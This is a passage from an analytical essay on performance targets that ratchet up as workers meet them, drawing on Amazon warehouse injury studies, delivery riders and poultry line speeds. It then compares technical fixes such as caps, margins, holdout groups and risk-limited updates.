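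Running a red light therefore no longer helps a rider meet the deadline, but it still leaves more time for other orders, so riders paid per delivery still gain from it. The platforms also promised to stop counting restaurant delays against riders' scores and to calculate customers' estimated arrival times using a speed of no more than 15 km/h, which should reduce the pressure from that second deadline. These announcements came too early to include crash or violation figures.

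### Truck drivers and ten-minute groceries

Monitoring can lead people to take more risks even when the target doesn't change. American truck drivers can generally drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window. Many used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to hide extra driving. Since December 2017, most long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

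*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers then complied better with the limits on their hours, especially at small companies, which had been slower to adopt the monitoring devices. But drivers at small companies also committed more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, and crashes did not appear to fall.

Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour and falsified the log to hide the extra hour. With a device recording the hours, the driver has only 11 and must average 60 to cover the same distance. The device measures hours well but doesn't enforce a safe speed, so pressure to finish on time can lead drivers to speed instead of falsifying their logs. This is evidence for a link between tight time limits and risk, but not for the effects of a target that is updated from drivers' behaviour, because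 the 11-hour limit stays the same however fast people drive.

In India, Blinkit and its rivals also promised a fixed time, advertising grocery delivery in ten minutes. Gig workers who went on strike in December 2025 demanded an end to ten-minute delivery because they said it made riders take risks. Deepinder Goyal, then head of Blinkit's parent company, replied that the short times came from having stores close to customers. He said workers packed an order in about two and a half minutes, and a rider then covered less than 2 km in about eight minutes, at an average of 15 km/h. He added that riders' apps showed no countdown to the promised time.

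If that is accurate, much of the speed comes from where the stores are, as in the warehouse with better shelving. But riders may go much faster than the average while they are moving. A rider who spends three of the eight minutes at traffic lights and the customer's gate must average 24 km/h to cover the 2 km in the remaining five. Even without a countdown, riders can feel pressure from customers or from the need to complete more orders. Blinkit dropped the ten-minute slogan in January 2026 after India's labour minister intervened, but changing an advertisement doesn't by itself give riders more time.

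Restaurants can create similar pressure without an app that learns. *Study on Instant Delivery Service Riders' Safety and Health* cites research on Korean restaurants whose quick-delivery programmes left workers little time and often put them in danger. It also cites a Greek survey in which 83% of respondents reported an intensive pace of more than 3.5 deliveries an hour.

Differences in pay could help separate the effect of deadlines from other pressures. *The "AI Mode"* (Lee, 2024) is a study of riders in the Netherlands and South Korea, based on interviews, online observation and Lee's own delivery work. Many full-time self-employed riders were frustrated by their loss of autonomy and insecure conditions, while younger part-timers were more curious about automatic dispatch, the "AI mode" of the title. Automatic dispatch isn't necessarily a target-setting loop, because software can assign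 orders without using riders' past speed to shorten the next deadline.

In the Netherlands, Thuisbezorgd employs riders through an agency for 16 to 40 hours a week and pays slightly more than the minimum wage, whereas Uber Eats pays self-employed riders per delivery. Stopping at a red light might therefore reduce an Uber Eats rider's pay, but not a Thuisbezorgd rider's. If the two groups had similar deadlines but different crash rates per kilometre on the same streets, pay would be a more likely explanation than the deadline.

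## Warehouse work rates, discipline and injuries

Injury risk is easier to measure for warehouse workers than for riders. American employers have to report both injuries and hours worked to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, whereas police counts of riders' crashes leave out the hours they rode. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case, partly because several teams inside the company have studied whether a fast pace injures people and reached different conclusions.

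Much of what outsiders know about those studies comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from Amazon, but only eight of the documents were internal papers on pace and injuries. Amazon called the report one-sided and pointed out that 135 people are a tiny share of its more than 800,000 American workers. Workers chose whether to come forward, so the interviews can show what rules some warehouses have, but not how common a complaint is.

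### How Amazon measures pace

The expected rate is the number of items a worker should handle in an hour. Workers at robotic sites reported expected rates to the Senate HELP Committee of up to 350 for stowing goods in storage containers and up to 450 for picking them out. People who sealed small packages with a machine had a rate of 600, or one every six seconds.

Takt time is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it to 13 seconds, and time spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a broken machine counted against him. At that pace, a worker who leaves the station for ten minutes misses about 46 scans. He can make them up by saving a quarter of a second on each item over a whole shift, but to make them up within the next hour he has to average about 11 seconds per scan.

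Amazon also counts "unknown idle time", which starts to accrue when someone has been logged off their workstation for 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Beyond an hour, Amazon calls it "time off task". In December 2023, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time explained that they had gone to the toilet several times. The manager subtracted 14 minutes for the walk there and back, in a building of about a million square feet, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

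Some of the pressure comes from games rather than discipline. At many workstations, people advance in these games by working faster, and a screen shows a leaderboard. According to software that managers use to check on workers, players become 20% more productive, though this may be because keen workers are more likely to play. Amazon says the games are voluntary and that it doesn't intend them to speed people up.

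### The slowest five percent

Each week, Amazon compares the speed of people who do the same job at the same site. The slowest five percent may get a write-up, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that this rarely happens. The rule covers entry-level workers who have at least 160 hours' experience and worked at least five hours in that job during the week.

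On its own, this would be a relative threshold, so somebody would always be below it. But according to internal documents from 2020, the worker's rate also had to be half the expected rate or less. The committee doesn't know whether that condition still applies.

A cut-off at half the expected rate gives very different results from a pure ranking. Suppose the expected rate is 300 items an hour and the five slowest of a hundred workers handle 140, 160, 175, 190 and 200. A pure ranking would flag all five, but only the worker at 140 is below the cut-off of 150. If everyone speeds up by 15 items an hour and the expected rate rises by the same amount, the cut-off rises by only 7.5, to 157.5. The slowest worker, now at 155, is still just below it. After another such round, that worker is at 170 and the cut-off is 165, so nobody gets a write-up, whereas a pure ranking would still flag five people.

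So the 2020 rule is weak evidence for a ratchet driven by rank alone, though managers may still apply one informally. At several sites, low-level managers had to check on their "bottom performers" every shift and coach them to go faster, and one said her bosses confronted her if she didn't. Kiosks at some warehouses show people how they rank against their co-workers. Someone who handles 200 items an hour against an expected rate of 300 may be safe from an automatic write-up but still have a manager pressing them to speed up.

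Workers also described taking less care to keep up, for example by not using ladders properly or by lifting heavy items without help. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that workers will trade care for speed in this way when an employer rewards only speed.

### A quota that moves

Amazon has repeatedly denied that it has quotas, and in June 2024 it said it had no "fixed quotas". The Senate HELP Committee calls this a word game. On a tour of a Maryland warehouse, its staff saw a whiteboard showing hourly rates for each job. Amazon had also written to members of Congress in 2020 about its "target performance expectations".

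Much of the disagreement may come from the word "fixed". In its reply to the committee, Amazon says that its expectations depend on what the team at a site is accomplishing in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. A number that the company recalculates from recent work isn't fixed, but workers still have to meet it.

This also describes a target-setting loop. It leaves out how Amazon now turns a team's pace into a number and whether the company still uses the 75% rule Stephens described.

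The adjustments may not cover everything that makes the work harder. A worker in Florida said the expected rate stayed at 300 packages an hour in extreme heat. Amazon replies that nearly all its North American fulfilment-centre staff work in climate-controlled buildings.

### Project Soteria

In the early months of the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company had stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020 and paused automatic write-ups for slow work about two weeks later. It also let people take unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May.

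Amazon set up Project Soteria, a study by several of its teams, to find out why injuries had fallen. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the analysts used more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They tested 42 variables, including customer demand, the weight people lifted, write-ups and earlier injuries. The number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight they lifted were among the variables most strongly linked to injury.

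At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work, and more than doubled after a second one or a final warning. The analysts suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. They concluded that pausing the write-ups had helped reduce injuries.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone with a sore shoulder may slow down, get written up for it and report the injury the following week. The risk would then appear to double even if the write-up did no harm. The pause coincided with the extra time off and other changes during the pandemic. Discipline also continued during the pause, as managers wrote more people up for behaviour, attendance and safety instead.

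The link between time off and injuries is also hard to interpret. Soteria estimated that 15 more hours of flexible time made an average full-time employee 15% less likely to report an injury. People who can rest when they're sore may avoid a worse injury, but they may also recover at home without reporting an injury they already have.

Soteria's analysts first asked Amazon to keep its pause on speed discipline while they continued studying the effects. Senior leaders refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without slowing work or delaying orders. In August 2020 the analysts suggested flagging the slowest three percent instead of five. Amazon used three percent when it resumed the discipline that October, but later returned to five.

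The analysts also looked for the highest rate that wouldn't cause more injuries. They calculated that pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 to 341 items an hour if Amazon made other changes, such as filling every position and giving people more than seven times as much unpaid time off. The changes also included many more write-ups, even though the same analysts had linked write-ups to injuries. The calculation resembles the steering described earlier, but with a limit on injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon used the result.

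In a later trial of job rotation, pickers at a warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of each shift in another job between April and June 2021. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and similar tissues) fell by 50%. Average picking speed dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. This was a small test, in one warehouse over three months, but it suggests that a firm doesn't always have to choose between safety and speed. The Senate HELP Committee saw no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, though Amazon's 2022 safety report, reproduced in the committee's *Appendix C*, describes job rotation in "select buildings".

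### Project Elderwand's limit

Around 2021, another Amazon team ran a study called Project Elderwand on how many times a picker at a robotic site could repeat the same movement before straining their lower back too much. It put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour allowing for an hour of breaks. The average picker did 2,398, nearly a quarter more, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

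Elderwand estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, according to the Senate HELP Committee. The limit would remove the same share of picks from an average shift, so the figure may describe the reduction in repetitions rather than in injuries. Elderwand also estimated that every extra 100 picks per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only 3% or 4%. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of harm, but they leave a lot of doubt about how many injuries the limit would prevent.

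To enforce the limit, Elderwand proposed adapting software that already offered workers a 30-second pause every hour. If someone was on course to exceed 1,940 picks, the software would stop assigning them work until they had taken a break. The team planned a preliminary trial to see how this affected operations, but acknowledged that it would be too small to show whether injuries fell.

Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in a Washington state hearing explained that the software hadn't been able to enforce the limit. That failure is a good reason to drop the software, but it doesn't show that people can safely exceed 1,940 picks. Amazon could have tested the limit more simply by lowering the expected rate. Instead it left the limit unenforced, and in 2023 several pickers told the committee that their expected rate was 350 picks an hour, 62%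 above the limit.

### Why Core AI found the opposite

In 2022 Soteria's analysts proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new container to a worker. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to review Soteria's work. After the proposal, Core AI ran its own analysis and disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. It found that workers who handled 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100.

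Core AI suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury. The Senate HELP Committee objects that this blames workers for being hurt. People do differ in how easily they get injured, whether or not "frailty" is a fair word for it, and any study of pace has to allow for that difference.

Such differences can hide an effect of work speed. In this invented example, everyone works a quarter faster in the last column than in the middle one.

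| Worker | Injuries per 100 workers at the old pace | Injuries per 100 workers at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| With a healthy back | 2, at 200 units an hour | 3, at 250 units an hour |
| With a sore back | 6, at 100 units an hour | 9, at 125 units an hour |

When everyone speeds up, everyone's risk of injury rises by half. But at either pace, the faster workers have a third as many injuries as the slower ones, so comparing workers with each other would make speed look harmless or even protective. Researchers have to follow the same workers as their pace changes to see the added risk.

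Core AI's data, which ran from May 2020 to March 2022, didn't let it track individuals over time, so it compared each person's pace and injuries on the same day. It acknowledged that some people might report injuries after slowing down. The data also didn't include expected rates, so someone who handles 200 units when expected to handle 150 looks the same as someone who handles 200 when expected to handle 250, even though the second person is under much more pressure. Core AI noted that a high target might make people rush and suffer more injuries per unit.

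Soteria has similar weaknesses. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that it hadn't controlled for other factors that affect both pace and injuries. He also disagreed that the pause in discipline had caused injuries to fall. Someone who already has a sore back could contribute to both teams' results. If they work slowly, get written up for it and are later injured, both write-ups and slow work look dangerous.

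A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, examined data from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites that handle smaller items, but little or none in several other parts of the business. The team couldn't explain the difference. Perhaps it arises because the robots bring the next container whether or not the worker is ready. An Amazon witness testified that the team should have allowed for changes over time and for how long people had worked there.

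Soteria's analysts had proposed a pilot of slower robots, which could have helped settle the dispute by comparing injuries at those sites with injuries elsewhere. Core AI recommended stopping the pilot, and Amazon did. Core AI preferred measures that wouldn't "substantially" impair productivity, and Amazon approved a trial that held short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for people in their first six months. The company concluded that these meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries among new workers. That result may be useful, but it doesn't show whether the pace of work affects injuries.

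### The Washington citations

In 2021 and 2022, Washington state's Department of Labor & Industries cited Amazon four times over conditions at its warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. In a letter included in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, Sanders quotes the department's finding of "a direct connection" between musculoskeletal disorders and Amazon's monitoring and discipline of workers. In one citation, the department accused the company of wilfully putting workers at risk.

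Amazon appealed, and in July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals vacated all four. *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), by the trade association Washington Retail, reports that he found Amazon's safety programmes robust, the department's evidence unpersuasive, and no substantial link between high injury rates and particular warehouse jobs. Amazon says that he heard six weeks of testimony, including evidence about Soteria's flaws, and ruled that the department had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous.

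The board let the decision stand that October. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that the department planned to appeal to a superior court, which could retry the case.

The ruling is a serious point in Amazon's favour, because the judge heard witnesses from both sides and the committee's staff did not. But the department had the burden of proof, so its failure to prove that the pace was hazardous doesn't show that the pace was safe. The ruling also covered only three warehouses.

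In December 2024, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement with Amazon that resolved a separate set of federal cases about lower-back and other musculoskeletal injuries. It required Amazon to take ergonomic measures across the company, meaning changes that fit the work to the people doing it. No court decided whether the pace of work had caused the injuries.

### Why the injury figures differ

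Amazon and its critics draw very different conclusions from largely the same OSHA reports. Amazon says that its American rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. The Strategic Organizing Center, a group backed by several unions, starts from 2020 in its May 2025 report *Failure to Deliver* and finds a fall of only 10% by 2024. The choice of first year explains much of the difference. The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 9.0 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2019, 6.6 in 2020 and 6.5 in 2023, so nearly all of the improvement came in the first year of the pandemic.

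OSHA's records also distinguish between lost-time cases, where an injured worker can't come in, and light-duty cases, where they can come in but can't do their normal job. The Strategic Organizing Center's figures for all of Amazon's warehouse and delivery sites show that the two have moved differently.

| Cases per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
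| Other recordable cases | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total, before rounding the parts | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Amazon emphasises the lost-time rate, which has more than halved. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may now give light duty to injured workers who would once have stayed at home. Light-duty injuries aren't necessarily minor. In 2024 there were 29,070 light-duty cases, which lasted an average of 58 days each and about 1.69 million days in total. The Nation (2024) reported that the light-duty rate in Amazon's warehouses in 2023 was 5.1 per 100 workers, against 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report under different codes.

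Amazon compares its warehouses' injury rate with the average for sites with more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in 2023, rather than the average for all warehouses, which was 4.8. It says its buildings in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The Senate HELP Committee points out that only 40% of them have more than 1,000. Both figures can be correct, since a few very large buildings pull up the average.

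A bigger problem is that Amazon employs almost 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its own injury rate largely determines the average it compares itself with. If large Amazon warehouses had an injury rate of 6 and all other large ones had a rate of 3, the average would be 5.4. Amazon would appear only 11% above average, even though its rate was twice that of its competitors.

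The Strategic Organizing Center reports 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 in non-Amazon warehouses. It counts lost-time and light-duty cases as serious injuries. For delivery sites, the comparison can favour Amazon. Its injury rate in the courier category was 6.3 in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7.

For 2025, Amazon reports that recordable injuries in its American warehouses fell by 16% and that the lost-time rate didn't change. Its text gives percentages instead of rates, but a 16% fall from the rate of 6.2 that the Strategic Organizing Center calculated for Amazon's warehouses in 2024 would give about 5.2. That would be the largest improvement since 2020, but the rate would still be well above the roughly 3.7 at other companies' warehouses in 2024.

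These rates don't show why people got hurt. Amazon's jobs may involve more repetitive lifting than jobs elsewhere, or its sites may differ from others in how thoroughly they record injuries. The Senate committee suspects that on-site first-aid clinics keep some injuries out of the official records. Amazon denies this and says that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

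Serious injuries at Amazon rose from 770 to 1,032 in the week of the Prime Day sale in July 2024, and reached 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. More people work longer hours in those weeks, so the counts would rise even if the risk per hour stayed the same. But the Strategic Organizing Center also cites internal Amazon reports, obtained by the Senate committee, in which injury rates were highest during peak seasons. Overtime and staff shortages could explain part of that. In the 2021 Prime Day season, Amazon filled only 71% of the jobs it needed to.

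Amazon also argues that speed can't be causing injuries, because its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. That is a good explanation, but delivery time doesn't measure a picker's hourly rate. Injuries could also have fallen because the work became easier on people's bodies. Amazon says that software that places goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height reduced the cumulative force on workers' lower backs by an average of 5%. That could offset some of the harm from a faster pace.

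### Do rates rise because people meet them?

The evidence that pressure for speed contributes to injuries is fairly good, but Amazon has some grounds for disputing it, and nobody has published a trial that would settle the matter. There is much less evidence that Amazon's expected rates rise because workers meet them, and most of it is testimony.

One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that managers were "never satisfied with any number" and that people who met their rate then had to beat their personal best. Another called it a "push game" to see how much managers could get out of people. Both accounts describe managers urging individuals to go faster, which can continue for years without the official rate changing. Any extra output would still enter the data Amazon uses to set its expectations.

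The published rates don't form a series because they don't all measure the same thing. Soteria's analysts used a rate of 282 picks an hour in 2020, but it's unclear whether workers achieved that rate or were expected to meet it. Elderwand's average for 2021 works out at about 266, which is what people actually did across many sites. In 2023, several pickers said in interviews that their own sites expected 350, so the last two figures don't show a steep rise.

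Amazon's method doesn't guarantee that the target will keep rising either. In the earlier example of eight workers, the target kept rising only because the slower ones left themselves a safety margin. We don't know how large a margin Amazon's workers leave, or how often slower workers quit. Their quitting would raise the average even without a margin.

Amazon could check from its own files whether the goals went up after people met them. A worker gave the committee a spreadsheet that compares one warehouse's output with its goals for each job and tracks how many units each person handled per hour. Managers at more than 60 sites appear to use the same spreadsheet. The committee's copy covers a single day, but Amazon could do the check with several years of these spreadsheets from one warehouse and a record of when the equipment and layout changed.

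## Technical constraints that stop a target from climbing

If a firm finds that its targets rise because workers keep meeting them, it can change how its software calculates the next target. Some of the obvious changes only slow the climb. We can compare them using two of the earlier warehouses, both with a first target of 100. In the settling warehouse, workers average $30 + 0.75T$ under a target of $T$, so the target levels off at 120. In the runaway warehouse, workers average 5 units above the target, so it rises by 5 every round until they reach their limit of 160. In both, injuries increase once workers average more than 110 units an hour.

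| How the software sets the next target | Settling: final target | Settling: final pace | Runaway: final target | Runaway: final pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last average | 120 | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| A fifth of the way to the last average | 120 | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| The last average, but never above 110 | 110 | 112.5 | 110 | 115 |
| The last average minus 2.5 | 110 | 112.5 | 157.5 | 160 |
| The last average minus 5 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
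| Half from the last average, half from people with no target | 104 | 108 | 105 | 110 |

People often work faster than the target to leave themselves a margin. A target of 110 therefore stops the climb in both warehouses but still leaves people working slightly faster than is safe.

### Slower updates

Updating monthly instead of weekly changes only the dates. Both targets pass 110 on the third update, after three months instead of three weeks. If the software moves only a fifth of the way towards the latest average each time, the settling target passes 110 on the fourteenth update and the runaway target on the eleventh, but they still end up at 120 and 160 respectively.

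Keeping old data slows the climb much more. If the software averages every week since the start, the weekly increases in the runaway warehouse shrink from 5 to 2.5 and then to about 1.7, and the target reaches about 123 after a year and 134 after ten. The settling target reaches about 114 after a year and 117 after ten. Hardt finds a similar slowdown in language models retrained on a growing pool of real and model-generated text. But Khorsandi and colleagues proved that old data don't change where a target settles.

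A firm that makes fewer updates may also make riskier ones. Farina and Perdomo want to reduce the number of models a firm deploys, since a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. Their algorithm searches for a stable mixture of models by roughly halving the range of possibilities at each step. For a single target between 100 and 160, the first trial would be 130. People in the settling warehouse would then average 127.5, so the stable point must be below 130, and the next trial would be 115. Six trials would find it to within one unit, compared with eleven rounds of ordinary retraining. But the first trial would set a target 20 units above the safe pace, because the method searches for stability and doesn't account for injuries.

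### Caps

A cap on the target works however strongly people respond, which makes it the simplest way to stop a runaway. But the firm needs to know something about the response to choose the right level. To keep the pace at 110, it would have to cap the target at about 106.7 in the settling warehouse and 105 in the runaway one.

The cap has to come from something other than workers' recorded speed, or it will rise along with the target. For lifting and picking, it can come from ergonomic research, as with the pick limit that Amazon's Project Elderwand calculated. For deliveries, it can be a minimum time based on distance, a lawful speed and the timing of traffic lights. Suppose a 3 km trip takes 12 minutes at 15 km/h, red lights add 3 minutes, and waits at the restaurant and the lift add 18. The deadline then can't be shorter than 33 minutes, even if most riders speed. A buffer like Meituan's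 eight minutes gives less protection, because the deadline still falls when the predicted time does.

A cap can also limit the wrong thing. The US Department of Agriculture sets a maximum line speed for American poultry plants, in birds per minute. Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, examined 1,047 workers at 11 plants running at 140 to 175 birds per minute. Of the workers they assessed, 81% exceeded a published limit for hand work that accounts for both force and repetition. The risk depended on the piece rate, which is the number of birds or parts each person handled per minute, and was no greater at plants with faster lines.

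The difference comes mainly from staffing. Four people sharing a job on a line running at 140 birds per minute handle 35 each, as do five people sharing the same job at 175. But if the slower line has only three people, each handles nearly 47, even though the plant stays within the cap. A warehouse would have the same problem if it capped the building's total output and then cut staff.

The evidence on piece rates has a weakness, because the risk score includes repetition and so tends to rise with the piece rate anyway. Workers with higher piece rates did not report moderate or severe pain more often. Perhaps people in pain had moved to slower jobs or left, but the score may also be a poor predictor of who gets hurt.

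Someone also has to decide when a cap may rise. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has proposed letting young-chicken plants under its newer inspection system run at 175 birds per minute. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*, the maximum would depend on how long an inspector needs to check a carcass, and plants would no longer have to submit yearly statements on worker safety. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports that the current limit is 140 and that unions warn the change will cause more injuries. The USDA replied that the proposal preserves food-safety inspection and that workplace safety is OSHA's job. A cap based only on what inspectors need would protect workers only if that speed also happened to be safe for them.

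A similar conflict can arise inside a firm. If the manager who has to ship the holiday orders can also raise the cap, the cap is likely to rise when the work is already most tiring. The firm could instead require approval from a safety team that doesn't report to that manager, and record the reason for each change.

### Setting the target below the average

The software can also set the next target by subtracting a margin from the latest average. In the settling warehouse, each unit of margin lowers the final target by 4 units, because people ease off a little after each reduction. A margin of 2.5 lowers the final target from 120 to 110.

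In the runaway warehouse, any margin below 5 fails to stop the climb. With a margin of 4.9, the target still rises by 0.1 every round. A margin of exactly 5 keeps the target at its current level, so the firm has to introduce it before the target has climbed too far. A small change in behaviour can start the climb again. If a new bonus makes people work 7 units above the target instead of 5, the target rises by 2 every round despite the margin.

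Hardt's regularised retraining works like a margin that grows with the target. The software adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the square of the prediction to its squared error, so that the best prediction becomes

$$T_{t+1} = \frac{y_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $y_t$ is the latest average output. With $\delta = 1/44$, or about 2.3%, the settling warehouse ends up at 110. The same penalty would let the runaway target rise to 220, far beyond what anyone can do, so people would reach their limit first. Doubling $\delta$ brings the runaway target to 110 and the settling one to about 101.5. A penalty that is large enough to make a target settle may still be too small to make it safe.

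Hardt also shows how to calculate from a regularised result where retraining would have settled without the penalty, which is useful for anyone who wants an accurate stable prediction. But using that figure as the target would be a mistake for a firm trying to protect its workers, because it would put back the 10 units that the penalty had removed.

### Learning from people without a target

Another way to hold a target down is to keep some people free of it and learn from their pace. If they handle 100 units an hour and supply half the data, the update in the settling warehouse is

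$$T_{t+1} = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5\,(30 + 0.75\,T_t) = 65 + 0.375\,T_t,$$

which settles at 104. The runaway update becomes $52.5 + 0.5\,T_t$ and settles at 105. The runaway stops because half of the data no longer respond to the target, which cuts the feedback strength from 1 to 0.5.

In Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output, any constant share of real data is enough to bring them back to the real source. A warehouse needs a larger share because its workers exceed the target instead of copying it. If only a tenth of the data comes from people without a target, the runaway target ends up at 145. Keeping the pace at or below 110 requires a share of a third in the settling warehouse and a half in the runaway one. The firm can exempt fewer people by giving their records extra weight, but a smaller group's average varies more by chance.

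Medicine has a similar problem. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers risk scores that doctors use to decide how to treat patients. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk with full treatment. Retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which leads to milder treatment and leaves the real risk at 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient would be better off if doctors knew the untreated risk was 50%.

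Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose not calculating a score for a randomly chosen group, the holdout set, and training the next score on that group's results. Patients in the group get ordinary care without a score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. Under the paper's assumptions, the total cost grows with only the two-thirds power of the population, so a population 1,000 times larger has 100 times the cost. The researchers argue that leaving these patients without a score can be more ethical than giving everyone an inaccurate one.

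In a warehouse, the people in the holdout group may be glad to have no target, and the firm bears most of the loss through lower output. But their normal pace is hard to measure accurately. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a real holdout set. Likewise, workers who say they ignore the target may still be responding to a leaderboard or a nervous supervisor.

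People in the holdout group who used to have a target may keep their old habits. If the group still handles 110 units an hour, the final targets are 112 and 115 instead of 104 and 105. A manager could also raise the targets by choosing fast workers for the group. People who know that their pace will affect colleagues' targets have a reason to slow down, which would bias the targets downward. Random selection, exemptions long enough for old habits to fade, and a promise not to judge anyone on these records would help.

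*Performative Learning Theory* proves a general trade-off between changing people's behaviour with predictions and learning from the resulting data. A warehouse that applies its target to every worker gets the target's full effect but loses its best evidence of how fast people would work without it.

### Counting harm in the loss

Adding a penalty for injuries has no effect on software that simply refits its target to past data. Suppose the loss is the squared prediction error plus a penalty for every recorded injury. When the software sets the next target from last month's data, last month's injuries are the same whichever target it chooses. The penalty is therefore a constant, and the best fit is still the average.

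For the charge to matter, it has to depend on the next target. The firm could, for example, add a penalty for targets above 110:

$$\tfrac12(y-T)^2 + \tfrac{w}{2}(T-110)^2.$$

Here $w$ is the weight on harm, which the firm estimates from its injury records. With $w = 1$, the target settles at 112 in the settling warehouse and at 115 in the runaway one. If some injuries go unrecorded, the firm will underestimate $w$.

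| Share of harm in the firm's records | Settling: final target | Runaway: final target |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 112 | 115 |
| 56% | about 113 | about 119 |
| 25% | 115 | 130 |

The middle row uses a figure from the poultry study, in which 44% of workers who had moderate or severe work-related pain in the previous year had told neither their supervisor nor the plant's nurse. Injuries like these "often go unreported", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study's worker safety data* (2025). Delay has the same effect as under-reporting. If a strained back takes six months to become a recorded injury, software that looks at only the last four weeks will miss most of the harm. The worker may also have left or changed jobs by then, and the firm may never connect the injury with the old target.

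An earlier paper, *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (2023), treats such limits as constraints. Its algorithm alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the penalty for breaking a constraint. It starts from a randomly chosen setting, so it doesn't guarantee that the first few rounds will be safe.

### Limiting the probability of injury

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, address this problem by starting from a setting known to be safe. The system becomes less cautious one step at a time. For a work target whose injury records come from the previous round, a step is allowed only if

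$$\text{recorded risk} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau \times \text{increase in target} \le \text{limit}.$$

The sampling margin allows for chance error in the data. The last term, called a performativity guard, allows for the extra risk that may appear once people respond to the new target. If $\tau$ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, every step stays within the limit with high probability. The process ends when the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

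Suppose the risk of injury per quarter is 1% under a target of 100 and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each extra unit. The firm sets a limit of 1.8%, a sampling margin of 0.3 points and a guard of 0.1 points per unit of increase. The first increase can be at most 5 units, because $1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8$. At 105 the recorded risk is 1.25%, so the next increase can be at most 2.5 units. In both warehouses, the increases keep halving and the target approaches 110 without passing it.

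Li and colleagues tested their method on credit data, with simulated applicants who made themselves look less risky to get approved. The method kept the rate of wrongly approved loans within the limit whenever the guard was large enough, and sometimes when it was smaller, but a larger guard required more rounds. They also describe a version that limits the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, for which they used 10,000 cases per round instead of 2,000. A similar limit might suit a workforce in which a few people bear most of the harm.

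Injuries are harder to control than loan losses, partly because they are rare. A firm with 5,000 workers could achieve a sampling margin of about 0.3 points. With 500 workers, the margin would be about 0.9 points, and the method would allow no increase because $1 + 0.9$ is above 1.8, which is inconvenient for the firm but safe for its workers. The paper also assumes a starting point with no loss, but people get hurt in warehouses even without a target, so the limit has to be higher than that background risk.

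Under-reporting is more dangerous because the method allows increases it should forbid. If 44% of injuries go unreported, the rule would allow a target of nearly 134, where the true risk is about 2.7%. The settling warehouse would reach 120 without any intervention, at a true risk of 2%. In both cases, the firm's recorded risk would stay within its 1.8% limit.

### Leaving out unsafe work

A firm can also remove records of work that broke the rules, such as a shift without a break or a delivery in which the courier ran a red light. This keeps dangerous shortcuts out of the data the software uses to calculate a reasonable pace, but it works only if the firm detects enough of the violations.

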